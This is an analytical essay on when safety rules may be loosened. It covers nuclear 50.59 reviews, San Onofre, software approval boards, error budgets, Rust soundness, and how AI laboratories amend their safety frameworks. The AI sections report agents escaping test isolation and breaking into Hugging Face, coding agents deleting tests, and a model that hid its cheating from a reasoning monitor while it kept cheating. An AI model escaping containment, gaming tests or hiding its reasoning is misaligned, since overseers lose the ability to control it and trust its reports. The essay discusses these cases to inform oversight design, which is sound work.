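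Under NEI 96-07, an operator that calculates the frequency of an accident may also usually treat an increase of up to 10% as minimal. If it calculates the likelihood that a component malfunctions, it may usually treat anything up to a doubling as minimal. Ten increases of 10% multiply the frequency by about 2.6, and ten doublings multiply the likelihood by 1,024. Other conditions should stop the increases long before that, because the equipment must still meet its design requirements and an accident must stay in its original frequency group. But the rule does not require operators to calculate probabilities, and they typically rely on engineering judgement for malfunctions. If operators judge ten increases to be "minimal" without calculating them, nobody can add them up and compare the total with a limit.

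The rule deals with the accumulation of small changes by updating the baseline. When an operator evaluates a change, it must treat every earlier change as part of the safety report, even if it has not yet sent the NRC the updated version. Two projects therefore can't both use the same margin. This works quite well for doses, because each increase makes the next permitted increase smaller and the guideline stays fixed. For the other criteria, the operator compares the changed plant with the plant as last modified, and no step in the evaluation compares it with the plant that the NRC originally licensed. Defenders of independent approval worry that people judge each exception against the last one, which is what the rule requires for these criteria.

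### Restoring the design or accepting the defect

Sometimes a part breaks or turns out not to match its description, though nobody proposed a change. For these cases, the NRC draws the clearest formal line in any of these fields between a bugfix and a relaxation. If the operator restores the part to its documented design, the work is maintenance and needs no 50.59 evaluation. The NRC says one way to identify maintenance is to ask whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. If the operator leaves the part as it is and rewrites the safety report to match, it has made a change and must review it under 50.59. This applies both to recent mistakes and to defects that have existed since the plant opened.

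During the 1999 rulemaking, one commenter asked the agency to cover only "proposed" changes and leave out these "de facto" ones. That would have let an operator relax a requirement by doing nothing. Under the guidance, if the defect is serious enough to need approval, the operator must get it before resolving the problem by changing the report. This loosens the idea of prior approval slightly, since the plant has already changed by the time anyone notices.

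A valve might take 12 seconds to close when it should take 10. Repairing it is a bugfix and requires no written justification. Changing "10 seconds" to "12 seconds" in the report is a relaxation, and the operator must show in writing that the slower valve meets the eight criteria to accept it without the NRC's approval.

Compensating measures get a separate review. If a valve's motor fails and a worker stands ready to close the valve by hand until the repair, the operator evaluates the effects of using the worker. It does not evaluate the broken motor as a permanent feature, because it still intends to fix the defect. For temporary alterations that support maintenance, this treatment ends after 90 days with the reactor at power, and a 50.59 review is then due. The time limit is useful because an operator could otherwise go on intending to make a repair for years. Other NRC rules require prompt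 correction of defects, but an operator that keeps postponing a repair never formally accepts the defect and so may never have to defend it.

Paperwork errors are harder to classify. An operator may freely correct a spelling mistake in the report. If the report doesn't match the plant, though, the cause may be a typing error or a departure from what the NRC approved, and the same edit would remove the mismatch in either case. The guidance warns operators to take care, but someone still has to find out which cause it was.

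### San Onofre

The best-known dispute over 50.59 concerns the San Onofre plant in southern California. Between 2009 and 2011 its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in both working reactors. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them, so the tube walls help keep radioactive material in. The new generators, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, each had 377 more tubes than the old ones, no central support column and a different system for holding the tubes in place. Edison evaluated the new design under 50.59 and concluded that it could install the generators without the NRC's prior approval of the design.

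On 31 January 2012 a tube in one reactor leaked, less than a year after its new generators went into service. Inspectors found that tubes had been vibrating and rubbing against each other. Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow between them. Edison never restarted either reactor and closed the plant in June 2013.

The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that the design changes were far too large for Edison to approve alone. An amendment would have required NRC review before installation and let the public request a hearing. Critics could later also cite a 2004 letter in which an Edison executive told Mitsubishi that the new generators would not be like-for-like replacements. Edison maintained that it had followed the rule, and an NRC inspection team concluded in July 2012 that the company had reviewed the major design changes as 50.59 required.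 The team did not settle whether Edison had properly handled changes in its methods of calculation.

Nobody fully settled the argument. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that Edison's plan to restart one reactor at reduced power amounted to a licence amendment, but the ruling covered only the restart, and the commissioners set it aside after the plant closed. In October 2014 the NRC's Inspector General reported that the agency's inspectors had missed weaknesses in Edison's evaluation in 2009, and that NRC officials disagreed about whether the replacement had needed an amendment.

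The critics have a good case that a redesign on this scale should have gone to the regulator. If experienced NRC officials could not agree on how the criteria applied to it, the criteria left the operator room for judgement. Whether an amendment would have prevented the leak is much less certain. The operator relied on a faulty model to judge whether the change made a malfunction more likely, and NRC reviewers would have started from the same model. They would have caught the error only by testing the model against other data or running one of their own. Written criteria can stop an operator from knowingly accepting more than a small extra risk, but they give little protection when the operator has miscalculated that risk.

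### Part 53 and the proposed changes to 50.59

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a separate set of rules that developers of new reactors can choose. Its version of 50.59 is section 53.1550, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*. It keeps the same structure, with written evaluations and reports at least every 24 months, but words several of the criteria as fixed ceilings. An operator needs an amendment if a chain of events becomes "risk significant" for the first time or exceeds the limits set for it, or if the calculated risk of the whole plant exceeds its performance objective. It also needs one if the change:

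- moves equipment out of the "safety-related" class;
- reveals a new accident that the design must withstand;
- weakens defence in depth, meaning the layers of independent protection, more than minimally;
- raises the consequences of such an accident more than minimally.

The restriction on new calculation methods also remains, with an added exception for methods in industry standards that the NRC has endorsed.

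A ceiling on total risk handles accumulation better than repeated comparisons with the plant as it was a year earlier, because every small increase counts against the same ceiling, however the operator divides them. But a ceiling also allows larger individual changes. If the ceiling is 10 units of risk and the plant is at 2, a single change that takes it to 9 would pass this criterion, although the same increase would clearly be more than minimal under 50.59. Applying the ceiling also depends entirely on the risk model, so an error like the one at San Onofre could affect every later decision.

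The NRC now wants to bring more of this approach into 50.59 itself. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the NRC has published a 553-page package of proposals in response to a May 2025 executive order. The agency's chairman said that the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an operator could show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment failure is minimal by calculating its effect on both the total yearly chance of reactor core damage and that of a large early release of radioactive material. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth.

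In 1999 the commissioners had refused to let operators use the published thresholds for these totals, because the NRC had designed the thresholds for changes that its own staff would review. The NRC's 2021 instructions to inspectors give another reason. A change might make an accident rarer but a safety system less reliable, leaving the chance of core damage the same. Under the present criteria, the less reliable system triggers a review whatever the total. A test based on the total could let the change through, unless the requirement to preserve defence in depth stops it. The NRC replies that risk models have matured a great deal since then and show weaknesses that the older analysis misses. That may be true, and a better model is a good reason to look at the total, but it does not justify letting an operator trade one safeguard against another without asking.

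The proposal would also let operators adopt new calculation methods without approval if the NRC has approved their programme for testing such methods. The agency argues that the present rule discourages companies from replacing old models with more accurate ones.

In July 2026 these changes were still proposals. The NRC has finalised a different rule, on reusing test data from government reactors, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations since the executive order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The article also described unusually high staff losses at the agency and a White House plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. A shortage of reviewers is an argument for letting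 operators decide more, but it also leaves fewer people to read the operators' evaluations afterwards, which the graded view depends on.

### Similar lines in chemical plants, medical devices and AI systems

US rules for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals (29 CFR 1910.119) set nearly the same first threshold as the nuclear rule. A "replacement in kind", which satisfies the design specification, needs no special procedure. Before making any other change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis and the effect on safety and health, and must specify who authorises the change. Under this procedure, there is no second threshold above which a regulator must approve the change, so the employer decides both what counts as a change and whether to make it.

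The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device before the company makes them. A company whose device contains AI may want to retrain the software many times after the device goes on sale. With its application, it can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but it has to apply again for a change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The plan is specific to one product, so it leaves less room for argument than a general word such as "minimal". But the FDA has to judge changes that nobody has made yet, based only on the testing procedure. The NRC's proposal on calculation methods involves the same tradeoff, and the NRC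 cites FDA guidance on computer models as the leading example of reviewing a company's process instead of each model.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to show that a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and to repeat that assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act explicitly allows changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, so a provider that describes a wide range of future behaviour at the start has more freedom later. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification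 but does not need an outside body's approval.

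## The case against approval boards in software

Many software companies give their engineers more freedom than a nuclear operator has under 50.59. An engineer at an online shop can finish a change in the morning and have it running for every customer by lunchtime, once a colleague has read it and the automated tests pass. Engineers call this continuous delivery. Its advocates object to change advisory boards, committees of managers and specialists from outside the team that meet every week or two to approve releases. They argue that these boards make software less safe as well as delaying its release.

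### Distant reviewers and large batches

*Streamlining change approval*, from Google Cloud's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) group, argues that people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do. A board member usually sees a summary and a risk rating, whereas a colleague on the team can read the edited lines and knows which other parts of the program depend on them. Similarly, shuttle managers at NASA headquarters received an 18-page analysis of O-ring erosion as a single chart.

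Boards also create queues, and changes that wait for the same meeting tend to go out together. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, and a team makes 50 changes between meetings. On average one of them is faulty, however the team releases them. If all 50 go out at once, the release fails about 64% of the time, and the engineers have 50 possible causes to check, some of which may have interacted. Undoing the release usually means withdrawing dozens of sound changes along with the bad one. If the team releases changes one at a time, the most recent change is the likely cause of a new failure.

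Continuous delivery replaces the board with several lighter safeguards. A colleague reviews each change, automated tests run on it, and monitoring shows soon after release whether errors have risen. If they have, the team rolls back to the previous version. DORA also recommends that teams flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, much as 50.59 sends only larger changes to the NRC for review.

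Small changes are easier to review and undo, but they can still do great harm. In 2006, an edit that removed a couple of lines made Debian's encryption keys guessable, and reversing it did not fix the keys people had already made.

### What the DORA surveys found

In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim compared teams that needed approval from an external body, such as a manager or a board, with teams that did not. External approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that it was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

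DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), which Forsgren and Humble also worked on, examined the same question with almost 1,000 new respondents. DORA asked them how often their organisation released the main application they worked on, how long finished code took to reach users, how long recovery took after a failure, and what percentage of changes degraded the service and needed a fix. It then sorted the teams into four groups. The low performers, 12% of the total, typically reported that 46–60% of their changes failed, while the other groups typically reported 15% or less.

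Respondents to DORA's survey were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if a board or senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures, and the data supported its hypothesis that extra approvals lead to slower releases, larger batches and more failures. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so some of the harm may come from confusing procedures.

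This is weaker evidence than the advocates' language suggests. DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample leans towards organisations that already knew these methods. A survey at one point in time also can't show whether boards cause poor performance or result from it. DORA itself observes that organisations often add approvals after bad releases, which would produce the same correlation even if the approvals had no effect.

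DORA probably misstates its earlier research in one sentence, which reports a negative correlation between heavyweight approval and failure rates. That would mean that boards helped, but a few lines later DORA cites the same 2014 survey as consistent with finding no benefit.

A more serious problem is that the way the failure rate is calculated favours small batches, at least if respondents count each release as one change. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of being faulty, and a board that catches half of all faults reduces this to 1%. If a team with a board releases 50 changes at a time, about 39% of its releases fail. A team with no board that releases each change separately reports a failure rate of 2%. The first team's reported rate is about twenty times higher, even though it ships half as many faults per change.

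The answers were also coarse. DORA's scale puts every failure rate from 0 to 15% in one band, so a team's answer would stay the same even if a board cut its failure rate from 10% to 2%.

*Implementing technology change*, by the UK regulator the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses financial firms' own records of more than a million changes that a sample of them made in 2019. Of those changes, 1.6% led to an incident. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, and the FCA questioned whether boards were an effective check.

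A high approval rate is hard to interpret, though, because teams may repair or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting, and major changes are riskier to begin with. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had lasted more than a year had fewer incidents, and it described manual testing and peer review as prone to human error. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports from the firm's own research that sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability or failure rates, but that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability. This evidence is a good argument against sending every change to a board, but it has little bearing on a board that reviews only proposals to loosen a safety rule.

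The surveys also count quick recovery as good performance. That makes sense for a shop's checkout page, but a safety violation, as Alpern and Schneider define it, can't be remedied. If a release breaks the logger in the earlier example, rolling back restores logging within minutes but doesn't recover the entries the system failed to write in between. DORA found that industry made no difference to its results except in retail, and its respondents included people in government, finance and healthcare. But it did not separate reversible failures from irreversible ones.

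### When AI writes the code

Peer review works because the reviewer knows the code and has time to read it. AI coding tools make both less certain. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people, about nine in ten of whom used AI at work. Among otherwise similar respondents, those who relied on AI more reported faster delivery but also more failed releases and unplanned repairs. DORA suspects this is partly because larger batches are harder to review.

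DORA also tested whether failures matter less when AI helps teams fix faults faster, as advocates of speed might argue, and found no evidence that they do. Unstable delivery went with worse products and more burnout, and these links were no weaker where teams used AI more.

More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell tools for the problem. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that the software company LinearB examined 2.7 million proposed changes and found that those written by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as the rest. Such changes may have no clear owner to see them through. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) describes a survey sponsored by a seller of AI review tools. Of the 377 engineers and managers surveyed, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivery, and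 only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written.

Even allowing for the sponsors' interest, the queues and large batches that advocates blamed on boards seem to be reappearing in peer review. Harvey (2026), who heads DORA, argues in *AI is an Amplifier* that engineering leaders must move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. If they do, automated tests will have to catch more faults. Who can edit those tests will then matter a great deal, particularly since AI coding agents sometimes alter or delete them.

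### Protecting the checks

Advocates of continuous delivery do restrict changes to the checks. In 2019 DORA suggested automated limits that developers can't exceed even with a colleague's approval, such as a cap on how much a change may add to computing costs. It also kept a role for boards in decisions that weigh time to market against business risk and need approval from higher up. Shipping on time with a known gap in the log is such a decision. So these advocates reserve some relaxations for people above the team, although they describe them as business decisions.

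Most companies release their software from one main version of the code. Platforms that store source code, such as GitHub, let them make this version a protected branch, which nobody may edit directly. A proposed change enters the branch only after the required tests pass and enough people approve. Under two-person approval, someone other than the author must agree, so no one can release a change alone.

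The platform also keeps a list of code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular folders, and blocks any change to an owned folder until an owner approves it. Some companies write policies as code. A rule such as "no program may go live unless it sends its log to the central store" becomes a short program that runs before every release. Loosening the rule then requires editing a file, which leaves a record and needs the file owner's approval.

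Suppose the security department owns the logging test, the list of exemptions and the list of tests to skip. The four patches from the earlier example would then need these approvals, with the two forms of the fourth patch in separate rows:

| Patch | What the team edits | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the logger | The team's own code | A colleague |
| Exempt retries | The list of exemptions | The security department |
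| Raise the tolerance to 5 in 10,000 | The logging test | The security department |
| Record the gap as a known issue | The issue tracker | None, and the test keeps blocking releases |
| Record the gap and skip the test | The list of tests to skip | The security department |

The repair goes out the same day, and all the relaxations go for approval to people outside the team who rely on the log. This is close to the strict position on relaxations, but it doesn't delay other changes. It also adds little work for the security department, because most changes never touch its files.

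The arrangement has gaps. If nobody owns the list of code owners, a team can remove the security department from it and then edit the test. Administrators can often bypass the protections. File locations only roughly show where a rule is defined. If the team's own code defines what counts as an "action", the team can narrow the definition without touching a protected file. An engineer who asks an AI agent for a change and then approves it may satisfy the platform's settings for two-person approval even though only one person has judged the change.

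### Error budgets

Google's engineers found a way to tolerate some failure without renegotiating the rule each time, and described it in their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The people responsible for a service first agree on a target, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. For a target T over a period W,

budget = (1 − T) × W.

A 99.9% availability target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days. If a bad release takes the service down for 20 minutes, the team has used nearly half of that and can keep releasing without anyone's permission, since failures on this scale are routine. If a second outage lasts 30 minutes, the team is 6.8 minutes over. Under a sample policy that Google later published, it must then stop all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

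The team could also get back within the target by lowering it. A target of 99.8% would double the budget to 86.4 minutes and put the team well within it. That is a relaxation, and Google's approach requires agreement from the product managers, developers and reliability engineers who set the target. The developers who want to release have a say but can't decide alone.

An error budget differs from raising the logging test's tolerance to 5 in 10,000 after the test has failed, even if the numbers are identical, because people set the budget before they know which failure it will allow. The budget also partly addresses the worry that a team benefits from a relaxation while someone else suffers the harm later, because a team that releases carelessly loses its freedom to release within the same month.

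Error budgets suit harms that are small, frequent and interchangeable, such as minutes of downtime. A bank couldn't sensibly set a monthly budget for transfers that create money, and NASA couldn't sensibly have set one for burnt-through joints on the Shuttle.

### Rust's memory-safety guarantee

The programming language Rust has a safety guarantee with no error budget. Its compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that could misuse memory. Programmers can switch off some of this protection in blocks marked "unsafe", where they must prevent memory misuse themselves. Provided those blocks are correct, code outside them should never cause errors such as reading memory that the program has already released. Rust programmers call this property soundness. It has to hold for every program the compiler accepts, so it is much closer to an invariant than an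 availability target is.

A soundness hole lets the compiler accept a program that it should reject. Closing the hole may break programs that people already use, and Rust also promises that code that compiles today will compile with later versions. Under RFC 1122, a policy the project adopted in 2015, fixing a soundness hole is one of the few reasons a new release may break existing code. Developers first estimate the damage by compiling publicly available Rust packages with the repaired compiler. If many would break, the project issues warnings for a while before enforcing the fix, but users cannot veto it.

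Changes to the language's guarantees follow a different process. Under the project's rules for RFCs ("requests for comments"), bugfixes can go through ordinary code review, but a substantial change to the language needs a written public proposal that anyone can comment on. The team responsible for that part of the language must reach consensus, and objectors have a final comment period of ten days.

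In April 2015, a few weeks before version 1.0, Rust's developers had to use both routes for one problem. A library function started a thread, a task that runs alongside the main program, and let it use its parent's memory. The function returned a guard object, and destroying the guard made the parent wait until the thread had finished. Developers realised that safe code could lose track of the guard without destroying it. The parent could then release the memory while the thread was still using it.

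The developers withdrew the thread function from the stable release. This was a bugfix because it restored the memory guarantee, although it inconvenienced everyone who had used the function. They also had to decide whether to let safe code lose objects in this way. After a public proposal, RFC 1066, they allowed it, and reclassified a function that deliberately loses objects from unsafe to safe. This was a relaxation because it let safe code do something Rust had reserved for unsafe code, but it left the memory guarantee intact. Rust did not get a sound replacement for the thread function until 2022.

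Rust library authors follow a similar convention. In *Language vision regarding safety guarantees*, one participant describes adding a safety guarantee to a library as a minor update. Another asks whether breaking a documented promise counts as a breaking change and is told, "Yes, always has been." Under the usual version-numbering scheme, authors give breaking changes a new major version number, so a program's owner has to choose to accept the weaker promise.

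A hole classified as a bug may still go unrepaired for years. In 2015, programmers reported one in the way the Rust compiler works out how long references to memory stay valid. It was still open in 2024, when a group published cve-rs, a library that exploits it to cause memory errors without any unsafe code. Nuclear operators can also intend to repair a defect for years without doing so. But the Rust project kept the hole on its public list of bugs and did not redefine memory safety to exclude it, so anyone who depends on the guarantee can find out where it fails.

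## The case for letting AI laboratories revise their own safety commitments

Rust's developers can show that a hole in the compiler is real by writing a program that exploits it. AI developers have made promises about harms that are much harder to demonstrate, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Most leading developers publish these promises in a frontier safety framework, a policy on when a model is too dangerous to train or release and what safeguards it needs. Each developer wrote its own framework and can largely rewrite it.

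Defenders of this arrangement say a company working on a new technology will get some of its rules wrong. If it can't correct them, it will either follow bad rules or quietly ignore them. They want senior people to approve each change and the company to publish it, but they don't think the company should need an outsider's permission. Some see this as temporary. Anthropic, for example, says third parties should eventually decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough.

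### Who can amend the published frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, updated its framework on 8 July with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under this policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, who also approves relevant decisions to develop or release models. Anthropic set up the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect a growing share of its directors.

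The board must consult the trustees before amending the policy, but it can go ahead if they object. The trustees' power over board seats gives directors a reason to listen, although that power works slowly. The trustees can veto one kind of decision. If Anthropic wants to proceed with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small, both the board and the trust must approve the report that makes this argument. But the policy also allows the board to remove that veto by amendment after only consulting the trust.

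A board vote is a governance-level decision because the board sits above the staff who have to obey the rule. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators recommended an authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Anthropic's board is less independent than that, because one of its members, chief executive Dario Amodei, answers for the company's revenue and proposes the amendments that the board votes on.

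The policy has no waiver procedure. The nearest thing is the officer's duty to make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which could have the same effect as a waiver if the officer reads a rule narrowly. Staff who suspect this can report it anonymously, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's conduct.

OpenAI has a different procedure in its Preparedness Framework, last rewritten in April 2025. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. Leadership can also act without waiting for the advisory group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, which take effect unless the board reverses them. At Anthropic, by contrast, an amendment needs the board's agreement to take effect.

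Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. Under the framework, internal councils such as the company's AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability. The company also commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and may then change the capability levels, tests and safeguards. The framework does not name anyone who must approve the revised text.

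### The engineering rules underneath

A framework is fairly general. Much of a model's containment comes from engineering rules about which computers it can reach, what the company logs and how training software scores the model's answers. OpenAI has described more of these rules since July 2026, when it disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that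 safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines are therefore far from being an invariant that a training run could violate.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a model through research, internal use and release to customers. The model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee oversees them. Because of the word "may", someone has to choose which decisions the group sees, a difficulty that screening under 50.59 also raises.

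The clearest engineering rule is that frontier models must train without access to the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced it in October, after a model in training reached an outside chatbot from a supposedly isolated environment. Models now practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had kept a few connections open after the Hugging Face attack for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack those connections, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

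Closing those weaknesses is a bugfix, whereas reconnecting the models would be a relaxation. OpenAI intends to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those safeguards would be. The published accounts also don't make clear who could approve an exception for a single training run or test. Requests for exceptions could easily arise, because OpenAI says only that "most evaluation" can do without the internet.

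Another rule concerns graders, the programs that score a model's work during training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI's Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing down its plans but went on cheating. The researchers recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning, and the simplest way to follow this advice is to keep the reasoning from graders.

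An engineer could break such a rule with one edit that sends the grader the whole transcript, perhaps so that it catches more mistakes. The scores might even improve. Rolling back the edit would not undo what the model had learned in the meantime. A company could protect the rule by giving the relevant files an owner outside the training team, as some software companies do with their tests.

Anthropic also has rules and plans below the level of its main policy. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. The company must either keep to the practices it describes or track and report noteworthy departures from them, and should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes practices that include isolating models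 during training, reviewing code and checking a model before the company uses it internally.

A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for improving the safeguards. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. It publishes former goals, in their original wording, in an archive called *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One was to develop an internal method of defeating Anthropic's own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty scheme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, and marked it complete in October after comparing its method with the bug bounty results. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, but readers can at least compare the result with the original promise.

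| What changes | Who decides | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The new text by the day it takes effect, and a summary of changes |
| Anthropic's Roadmap goals | The policy names nobody | A record of changes, with old goals archived |
| Practices in Anthropic's Risk Reports | The policy names nobody | Noteworthy changes, usually in a later report |
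| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a delegate, with a recommendation from the advisory group | The new text, once published |
| OpenAI's rule on internet access in training | Unclear | Whatever OpenAI announces |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The framework names nobody | The new text, once published |

It makes sense for changes at the lower levels to need lighter approval, as small changes to a nuclear plant do. But the published promises depend on the engineering rules. Engineers can weaken the safeguards while the company's framework stays the same, so someone who reads only the framework won't see the change.

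### Thresholds written before the science

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left later levels mostly undefined, because nobody knew what much more capable models would be like.

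Some details of the first version turned out badly. It required a full round of testing after three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic doubled the interval to six months in October 2024 because the short deadline had led teams to test often when they could have been developing better tests. At the same time, it stopped using tests fixed in advance, on the grounds that they might miss new risks or raise false alarms. The most accurate tests were also changing too quickly for the board to approve each one beforehand. This is good evidence for letting laboratories revise their commitments, since a company bound to the three-month rule would have kept doing worse safety research in order to comply.

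Thresholds were a harder problem because, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0, the capability levels it had set in advance were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing a knowledge test doesn't show that a model could help an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

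This uncertainty does not by itself favour looser rules. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and considers this a success of the old policy, because having to comply pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests.

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard the drafting can be. Anthropic wants to know when AI is speeding up the development of AI so much that every other danger could arrive faster. Version 3.4 counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also counts if the pace of progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and further acceleration likely. Here, doubling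 the pace means achieving two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, together they give a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to

9 × 9 = 81,

so the pace has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

In July 2026 Anthropic settled another ambiguity. Suppose progress without AI's help has slowed to threefold a year, but AI keeps it at the old rate of ninefold. Without AI, a ninefold gain would take two years, so AI has doubled the pace. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because progress is no faster than before and might never accelerate. That November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the evaluation nonprofit METR published findings that Anthropic's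 models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Because of Anthropic's decision, applying the threshold to such a finding also requires knowing how fast models improved before AI contributed much.

Anthropic gives a sensible reason for each of these revisions, but a revision that clarifies a rule can also loosen it. Until February 2026, the policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation.

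### What version 3.0 replaced

The biggest change in version 3.0 concerned pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", so Anthropic would have to stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

Anthropic's RSP had always let the company loosen its own restrictions in some circumstances, though few readers noticed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace this exception through the footnotes. The first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's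 thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also invest significantly in urging the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) splits the old requirements into two lists. The first contains what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The second list now includes protection against model theft by the most capable states, which the old policy would have required at a later level.

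Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is managing the risk well, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. It makes no promise to delay in the remaining case, where at least one competitor is close behind and careless, and it considers that case likely enough to prepare for. In April 2026, Anthropic added to the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

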